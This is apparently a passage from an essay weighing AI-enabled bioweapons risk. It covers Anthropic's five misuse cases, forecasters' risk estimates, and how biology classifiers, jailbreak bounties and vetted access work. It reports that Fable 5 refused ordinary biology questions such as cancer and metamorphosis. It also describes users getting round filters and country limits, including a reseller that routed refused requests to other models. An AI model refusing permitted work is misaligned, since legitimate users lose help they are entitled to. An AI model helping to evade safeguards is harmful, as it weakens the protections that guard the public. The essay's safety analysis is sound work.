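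The value of a pause depends on the rate of attempts. The earlier invented calculation used two rates, five attempts a year and one every ten years, and the record suggests that the actual rate is the lower of these or lower still.

A database of attacks also leaves out plots that police stopped and projects that people abandoned, and the Oregon case shows that an attack can pass for an ordinary outbreak for a year. Even if no terrorist started an epidemic in the 42 years after the Oregon attack, the risk of one could still be as high as about 7% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level.

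### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence about people who already use AI is newer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of it concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but one part describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence about its own platform.

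The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. All of them had bypassed the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries.

| Case | User | What Claude did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists with civilian and military ties, through a platform that resold access to dozens of researchers | Edited research documents and wrote much of the platform's code | A filter blocked the first request, and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days |
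| 2 | One researcher at a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A customer of another reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Filters did not block it |
| 4 | A state-supported researcher with a stated medical aim | Helped to build a collection of data and a design program | Filters largely let it through, and Anthropic banned the account for evading country limits |
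| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with design work and wrote progress reports | As in case 4 |

The first case began in May 2026 with a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and can be used either to prepare for a disease or to make it worse. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told government authorities and the other AI developers affected.

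The operator returned with new identities and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went instead to more permissive models from other companies. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit the resulting work. Anthropic infers that the project had moved beyond a funding proposal.

In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The plan was at a very early stage, but the data suggested that the researcher's group probably had the virus.

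In the third case, Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The application stressed making a virus weaker, so the filters let it through. They also let most of the last two cases through, because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague.

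Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable potential for misuse. Anthropic did not publish how many had that potential, so the rate of dangerous use can't be calculated. The search does show that scientists at such institutions use Claude despite the restrictions, and that Anthropic can find at least some of them.

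Anthropic treated the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also used them to argue for offering advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

### What the company could see

Anthropic chose these five cases from a larger number because it thought them notable, so they are examples of what can happen and cannot show what is typical. Outsiders have no access to the conversations. Khaama Press reports in *Anthropic Blocks Suspected Attempts to Use AI for Biological Weapons Research* that Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and public health expert, reviewed the report before publication, but that does not mean she checked the evidence. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that the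 media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without question. He also notes a wider accusation that AI companies create panic to show off their models' power.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposed remedy, since it would run the vetted programme. But the report also embarrasses the company by disclosing that a banned operator came back within days and that Claude wrote much of the code for getting round its own refusals. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these details out.

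The company cannot see users of open-weight models or of its competitors' models, and it sees only part of what its own users do. In the first case, it had no stored conversations for some of the traffic. It also cannot see what users later do in a laboratory. Its estimate that the help in the second case was mainly clerical is therefore its own judgment, made without a control group or experimental results to check it against.

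Anthropic's report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The case shows that Anthropic can recognise a weapons project when users make their purpose obvious, and none of the report's five biology cases contains similar evidence. This is mild reassurance at best, because someone planning a biological weapon has more reason to hide it and can easily claim a medical purpose.

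Anthropic makes this point with a Soviet example. Most of the scientists in Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation that did much of the Soviet weapons work, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became its second-in-command before defecting in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. If a scientist did not know what the work was for, even a complete record of their conversations with Claude might not reveal it.

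### Alarmed and sceptical readings

Several headlines went further than Anthropic did. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* called the biology cases perhaps the most worrying in the report. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applied the phrase "evidence of capability" to the five cases, although Anthropic had used it to describe its laboratory evaluations of models.

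Andrew Weber, a former Defense Department official, called the report a warning sign and wanted to restrict the best AI tools for biology to trusted researchers under oversight, Khaama Press reports. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) was alarmed that the only barrier had been a company's voluntary action. Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, similarly complained that Americans were "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams.

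Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against gain-of-function research, gives the most alarmed reading. In *Anthropic Park*, he argues that the work in the first case could produce nothing useful and that the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm. He takes the operator's quick return as a sign of a hidden agenda. In *Anthropic Park 2*, he complains that commentators ignored the fact that the users had hidden their identities, something he does not expect conscientious scientists to do.

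Hiding is weaker evidence of guilt than he suggests. Claude is not available in these countries, so anyone who uses it there has to conceal their location, even for harmless work. The instruction to keep the fifth researcher's reports vague is stronger evidence, but scientists also guard unpublished results, and staff on a national programme may have had orders to do so.

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, said many if not all of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account of reporting in the journal *Science*. Researchers often study changes that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus causes disease or how to treat it. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a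 state weapons programme. He would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic may have some of this information, but it published none that would let an outsider judge.

The objection that matters most for uplift came from Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who saw no example in the report that the scientists could not have achieved without AI. He added, however, that AI puts such methods within reach of more people and that the risk of discovering entirely new ways to make a pathogen more harmful is "very real". Wain-Hobson, who quotes both Eloit and Koblentz, observes that people with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger while academics played it down.

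The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wain-Hobson objects to the research itself, and would even if the scientists had written every word themselves. Eloit asks what Claude added. Someone who agrees with both has a strong reason to want tighter control of dangerous research, but these cases give them little reason to want to stop training models. One academic quoted in *Science* also worried that companies such as Anthropic could now decide which research should continue and shut down the rest. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a satire on how AI companies see her field, points out that institutions and governments already regulate work with viruses.

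### What other developers have disclosed

The closest thing to a record of misuse by ordinary users comes from OpenAI, through press reports. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the paper that most of the questions were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). A Korean summary of the same story, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”* (이, 2026), reports that some answers were detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify investigators.

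ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the hundreds of people who asked are roughly one user in a million. Asking is also far short of attempting an attack. Some of them were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and anyone planning a poisoning was not trying to start an epidemic. Yet one in a million is far above the rate at which Righetti expects capable people to attempt an attack, and the count includes only the people someone noticed.

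Google has disclosed a single attempt, in which someone tried to get its Gemini model to provide a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making weaponised biological agents, according to a BBC article that Wain-Hobson quotes. He does not say who the person was or whether the attempt made any progress. No other developer or government appears to have published case studies comparable to Anthropic's since September 2026. Governments may know more than they have disclosed, but the public record of AI misuse in biology still consists mostly of cases that Anthropic chose to publish.

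### Trained users and the case for a pause

The record gives some support to the claim that AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but only for trained users. All five of Anthropic's cases involved scientists, at least some of whom had access to the necessary laboratories, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI helps novices. The *Wall Street Journal* report shows that untrained people ask ChatGPT about biological weapons, but it doesn't show that any of them got further than they would have with a library. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

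*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The documented cases fit the concern about states better than the concern about less-skilled actors.

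There is also a hint of marginal uplift between model generations. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave one scientist mostly clerical help over several weeks, while Opus 5 drafted another scientist's entire application in an hour. But the scientists had different tasks, and a grant application is an early step. If a project takes three years and the application normally takes a month, a model that writes it instantly shortens the project by less than 3%. Removing a year of failed experiments would matter far more, but none of the cases shows a model doing that.

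A pause on frontier models might also not cover the tools that trained users need most. A bioengineering researcher writing in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks thinks that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but cannot invent a wholly new one. The researcher attributes most of this to specialised design tools, which cost a fraction as much to build as Claude or GPT, and expects that slowing frontier models would probably not prevent biological threats. Any design would still need a trained technician to produce it, but tens of thousands of people have those skills.

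## Expert forecasts and risk calculations

As far as the public record shows, no terrorist has ever started an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory, so nobody can estimate the yearly risk by counting cases. Analysts instead break the event into parts for which they have some evidence, estimate each part and multiply. In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected deaths a year = people who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths if it succeeds

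Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of which have no deaths. If the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is one in a thousand each year, that comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The calculation multiplies how often people attempt an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths if it does. Past plots are evidence about the first term, and natural pandemics are evidence about the last. Trials of novices measure only part of the middle term, and forecasters have to use judgment to fill the gaps.

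### Righetti's six inputs

Righetti's report for GovAI, the source of the earlier estimate of one attempt about every 60 years, expands this formula into six inputs. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and he defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on total biological risk because it leaves out state programmes, larger groups and agents such as anthrax.

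Four of the inputs depend on a person's training. The table gives his best guess for each, with a 90% range in brackets.

| Input | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Other science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Chance of making a virus in a working laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | about 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
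| Chance that someone who can do that also overcomes the practical obstacles, such as detection | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

The fifth input is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20% (10–40%). An attacker might pick a virus that spreads poorly between people, or health authorities might contain the outbreak. The sixth is the number of deaths from such an epidemic, which he puts at 2.5 million (100,000 to 10 million).

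For people with doctorates, 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million gives a successful release in about 0.6% of years. The other two groups add about 0.2%, for a total of about 0.8%, or one release every 125 years. If a fifth of these become epidemics, the yearly risk of an epidemic is about 0.16%. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range, and got a median of 0.15% (0.02–1.4%). About three-quarters of the risk comes from people with doctorates, although the other two groups outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

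Some of the inputs rest on loose comparisons. Righetti estimated how long a would-be attacker would keep going by studying past terrorist plots, and checked his estimate against diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of people give up each time the required effort doubles, so of those who put in a month's work, only about 8% would still be trying after a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed today are among that 8%. An AI model would therefore add many successes only if it could help ordinary graduates finish the work within three to six months.

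The number of people who would attempt a biological attack is the hardest input to estimate. Past biological plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Righetti also used plots to assassinate American presidents as a rough stand-in for extreme violence, which gives about 0.1 per million. Some of the forecasters he consulted estimated as many as 100 per million graduates, but he thought they had misread the question. His own figure, 0.03, is a compromise between the first two.

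### What AI changes in the calculation

Righetti then imagines an AI system that, in a randomised trial, enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The system also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He raises his estimate of the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11%, that of people with doctorates from 20% to 40%, and everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubles the share of the two less trained groups who would try, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

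In this scenario, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05% (0.15–12.75%). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range roughly 1,200 to 305,000). Graduates account for about 60% of the risk, so AI shifts most of the danger from specialists to people with general scientific training.

Uplift trials cannot test the assumption that willingness doubles. Without that assumption, the same central figures give a yearly risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. One of Righetti's reviewers considered assuming higher willingness but decided this was too speculative, and two others made similar comments.

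Righetti's threshold is also far above anything a laboratory trial has found. The Active Site trial's best estimate was that mid-2025 models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. If that ratio applied to graduates and everyone else in Righetti's formula, the yearly risk would rise only from about 0.16% to 0.18%, adding about 400 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 2.5 million people. Applying the same ratio to people with doctorates would add nearly three times as many deaths, because they start with a much higher chance of success and are more likely to try.

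Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. Between the two cases, their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% for annual risk and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths. Righetti gave them a draft containing his reasoning before they answered, so their estimates support the calculation less than they appear to. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

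Righetti concludes that a risk of this size demands action but "not overreaction". He favours filters and controlled access, which he likens to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. His advice covers only AI that stays within the abilities he describes, so it does not address the argument that a pause is needed because later models will exceed them.

### Forty-six experts and 22 forecasters

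The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a larger group of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen anyone else's estimates (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME story that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. Righetti drew on the answers for several of his inputs, so his report and the survey are not independent evidence.

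The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, a figure that covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The researchers then asked how the risk in 2028 would change if AI had various abilities by early 2026. The median expert put it at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts gave similar figures for some other abilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

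The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports how much experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, almost back to their original estimate, if governments and developers also put two protections in place. One was mandatory screening of DNA customers and their orders in major economies. The other combined defences against jailbreaking with a requirement that frontier models have closed weights.

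If the experts are right, these measures would remove about 90% of the increase in risk, and a pause could prevent only the remainder. But the second measure would ban open-weight frontier models. The survey therefore does not support the idea that filters on some companies' models would be enough while others publish their models' weights.

Most experts in the survey expected the abilities it described to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

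### After the Active Site trial

The institute later tested forecasts against a measured result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks, before Active Site had its results.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with models |
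|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. The superforecasters' were the most accurate, but the groups were small, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed in the trial. If their 27% forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The trial did not clearly rule out their forecast of uplift, though. The median forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for that ratio.

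Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. This small change is reasonable even though the result was a large surprise, because most of the risk in Righetti's baseline comes from trained people and the forecasters were also counting accidents, so a trial of novices should not change the total much.

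The forecasters also estimated the yearly risk they would expect if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. If 5% of participants succeeded with the internet and 25% with models, a fivefold uplift, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the people with models succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They forecast lower success rates for the model group, with medians of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If risk rises steadily between the results they considered, an 11% success rate would correspond to a yearly risk of about 0.4%.

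Anyone who accepts these forecasts has little reason to pause AI over the risk from novices. But the same method badly underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test, so the 11% could be too low.

### From probabilities to deaths

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. The survey counted only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so the rise means at least 1.2% × 100,000 = 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The table also gives the result for Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

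| Change in median yearly risk | Extra expected deaths a year at 100,000 per epidemic | At 2.5 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% to 1.5%: AI matches top virologists on the test | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 0.3% to 1.25%: AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 950 | about 24,000 |
| 0.3% to 0.4%: the same, with both protections | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.3% to 0.7%: fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial | 400 | 10,000 |

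The last row is approximate, because the follow-up survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage but kill fewer people. Righetti told his reviewers that a pandemic that kills at least 100,000 people has roughly a 5% chance of happening in any year. Even at 1.5%, human-caused epidemics would be less than a third as likely.

The second and third columns differ by a factor of 25 because a few very large epidemics account for most of the deaths. Suppose nine epidemics in ten kill 100,000 people each and the tenth kills 10 million. The tenth causes more than 90% of the deaths and raises the average to about 1.1 million, so an estimate based only on typical epidemics would be too low by a factor of eleven.

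Extremely rare epidemics also account for more than half of the average death toll in historical estimates. Most of the sources that Righetti compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Nobody knows whether an attacker could cause an epidemic that large. The experts in the survey thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical pattern implies, perhaps because such a virus is hard to design on purpose.

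Uncertainty about the inputs raises the expected number of deaths. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of his simulated results, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by factors of ten, their mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000. A government that wants to minimise deaths should use the mean, since it accounts for the possibility that the risk is much larger than the median.

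Rare, very large epidemics are directly relevant to the case for a pause. In a second scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps discover a virus that could cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only a little further, from 1.05% to 1.3%, because the same number of people can make a virus. But he raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. New viruses therefore account for about three-quarters of the total increase in expected deaths over a world without AI, and help with known viruses accounts for the rest.

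The ability to help with new weapons is also the one that a pause could still delay, according to the developers' own threshold decisions. This is a better argument for a pause than the novice trials provide. But it depends on Righetti's assumption that the average epidemic would be four times as deadly, and there is very little evidence for or against that figure.

### How far to trust the numbers

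The conditional forecasts have already failed one informal check. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had reached that level by the time Parry and colleagues ran the second survey, yet their median forecaster put the risk at 0.3%, the same as the first survey's baseline. The two panels had different members, but the second survey asked about a slightly broader event, which should have made its estimate a little higher.

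Most likely, the forecasters took the condition to imply other changes too. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and is told to imagine it in 2026 will also imagine that AI in general is advancing much faster than they thought, and will raise their risk estimate accordingly. When the ability arrived and little else changed, the 1.5% estimate no longer applied. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore probably reflects more than the effect of a good score on a virology test.

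The experts' median risk was 1.25% for enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza and 1.5% for a high test score, even though the first would change the world much more. The difference may be noise, but if the experts had thought through what each scenario meant, the influenza figure should have been clearly higher. In Righetti's formula, raising only the graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 50% multiplies the yearly risk by about ten, whereas the experts' median for the influenza scenario rose only about fourfold.

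Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, those two figures imply five and 1,000 expected deaths a year. The range narrowed after forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, though this could reflect their influence on each other as well as what they learned.

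Relying on the best forecasters changes the risk estimate only a little. The fifteen people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Superforecasters and specialists can also disagree far more than they did in these surveys. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in an earlier forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts.

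Waiting to see which forecasters are right would take too long. The chance of twenty years without a human-caused epidemic is 94% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and still 74% if it is 1.5%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, lists checking expert estimates against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem.

The usual defence of these numbers is that the alternatives are worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on the same tournament's forecasts and defends them as probably the best estimates in the world, while accepting that they may be wrong. This defence is fair, because a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide whether to act, and its decision implies a number anyway. But the difference between a median of 0.3% and one of 0.7% is small compared with the disagreement among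 the forecasters, and should not settle a decision as expensive as a pause.

Larger trials could give more precise estimates of laboratory success, and tests of DNA companies could show how often a suspicious order gets through. Information on how many people attempt biological attacks is mostly secret. For example, public records of ricin cases in the United States imply that about 0.3 people a year intend to use the poison, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number is above ten. Intelligence and police agencies know about plots that never became public, and even a rough count from them could narrow the estimates more than another survey of experts.

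## Whether filters and release restrictions hold

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected DNA screening, jailbreak defences and closed weights for frontier models to together remove most of the risk that AI adds. Experience since then suggests that jailbreak defences and closed weights depend on each other. Filters on models that developers run themselves have held up better than Karnofsky feared in 2024, at least against novices, but no filter protects a model that anyone can download.

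### How an output filter works

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's filters as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous content. Anthropic writes rules about what to block and allow, prepares training examples from the rules, and trains the classifier on those examples. The classifier is separate from the main model's training to refuse, so someone who talks the model into answering still has to get the answer past the classifier.

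A classifier can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose users ask ten million biology questions a day, and ten of them come from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones would stop nine dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Nearly everyone it stops is innocent, so a block is very weak evidence that someone intends harm, and a stricter filter would mainly burden ordinary users.

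*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's test of an early version of its classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. The attempts worked 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and made the model about 24% more expensive to run. Later versions are cheaper, which fits Amodei's cost estimate of close to 5%.

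A filter with a 4.4% failure rate can still help a developer notice a weapon project, because such a project needs many answers. A person who needed 30 separate answers would make about 680 attempts, and the filter would block about 650 of them. This calculation doesn't hold if the person finds one method that works on every question, so developers worry most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a whole subject.

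### The wider restrictions of 2026

The filters that Anthropic introduced in 2025 were meant only to keep novices from making known weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not extended them to novel weapons because blocking every use that might contribute to one could slow beneficial research. The company was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

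Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so the company launched it in June with almost all biology questions blocked, far more than it had blocked four months earlier.

| Model | What the biology filter stops | What the user gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 (May 2025 to February 2026) | Information needed to make a known weapon | No answer |
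| Claude Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Almost all biology | An answer from a less capable Claude model |
| Claude Fable 5 since August 2026 | Harmful requests and many dual-use ones, including virology, toxicology and drug design | An answer from Claude Opus 5 |

Anthropic accepted at launch that the new restrictions would frustrate some users, and they did. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, found that Fable 5 would not answer any of his questions. "I can't even say the word 'cancer'", he said, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He suspected that the biology in his chat history was triggering the filter. Other users reported that the model would not discuss mitochondria or explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, the latter according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar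 Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

Unutmaz's guess is plausible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filter checks everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so text that a user never typed can trigger it. Anthropic also charges customers for requests that the biology filter stops before the model writes anything, and says it does this to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

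Anthropic retrained the classifier in August, and in the company's tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

The August figure covers only harmless requests that were wrongly blocked. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" stops harmful and dual-use requests, but published no rate for the dangerous requests that get through. A classifier can block fewer harmless requests because it has become better at distinguishing them from dangerous ones, or because its makers have moved the boundary between what it allows and blocks. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving, and its text also credits the classifier with better judgment. Without a rate for the dangerous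 requests that get through, nobody outside the company can tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

Dual-use requests are difficult because the same question can be both dangerous and useful. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked questions about such toxins would also have blocked the scientists who developed captopril.

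A biologist blocked by the filter loses the difference between Fable 5 and the best model that will still answer. Marginal uplift is the same difference, measured for an attacker. A pause would impose this loss on biologists and extend it to programmers, lawyers and everyone else. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in defending the broad filter, saying the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Fable 5's release changed almost nothing for working virologists, but other users got the model at once.

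The refusals also affect scores in outside tests. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score lower on biology than older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. Judging what a model knows from such scores therefore requires checking whether the safeguards were on. The overall trend is still upward, even when SecureBio counts refusals against a model's score.

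### How often people get past the filters

People have sometimes got past these safeguards. Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 testers a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026. They and other outside testers found some universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent by February, though more slowly than it had hoped. Most of the methods also made the model's answers worse.

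Over the same period Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak, a better result than its earlier forecast that a good one would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also found none when it searched private forums, but it acknowledges that it may have failed to get into the places where people share them.

Anthropic argues that an occasional gap in its safeguards is tolerable because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a bypass that works for a day would not help much. That assumption is reasonable for troubleshooting, where people cannot know their questions until something goes wrong, but it is weaker for planning, because a person might draw up a detailed plan in a single session. Anthropic says it cannot be confident that short sessions give no meaningful uplift.

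The assumption also concerns one company at a time. If five companies each independently had a gap on one day in ten, at least one of them would have a gap on 41% of days. The first misuse platform in Anthropic's September report used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so its operator did not need a gap. The weakest filter on a sufficiently capable model therefore matters more than the strongest one. A government that relied on filters would have to set a minimum standard for all developers.

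Outsiders have little evidence for judging how strong a filter is. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, MCNAIR's critique of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that Anthropic gave third parties a nearly final model to examine for several other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. A filter is also useless if someone steals the model. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes skilled insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

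The evidence that the filters hold is fairly good for novices using Anthropic's models. It is much less reassuring for trained scientists, whose requests often look like ordinary research. The filters let most or all of the work through in three of the five misuse cases.

### Managed access

Anthropic concluded from those cases that a classifier cannot reliably infer a user's intent in highly technical work, so it cannot allow beneficial uses while stopping harmful ones. Anthropic now believes that vetted programmes are "the only safe way" to offer frontier biology. These programmes would need account and institutional information to check that users are legitimate, and stored records of use to detect misuse. Anthropic would keep filters for the most dangerous content.

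Managed access already existed on a smaller scale. By February 2026, one large life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people from the biology filter, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic also served models without the filter on secret US government networks, where the user's security clearance serves as vetting. Since Anthropic tightened the rules in November 2025, large organisations no longer get a blanket exemption and must show which employees need one. Anthropic also considers whether an organisation's work could itself add to the risk of harm.

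The newer programmes give access to more capable models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company worked with the US government to develop its access programme for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest model in the series is also open only to vetted organisations.

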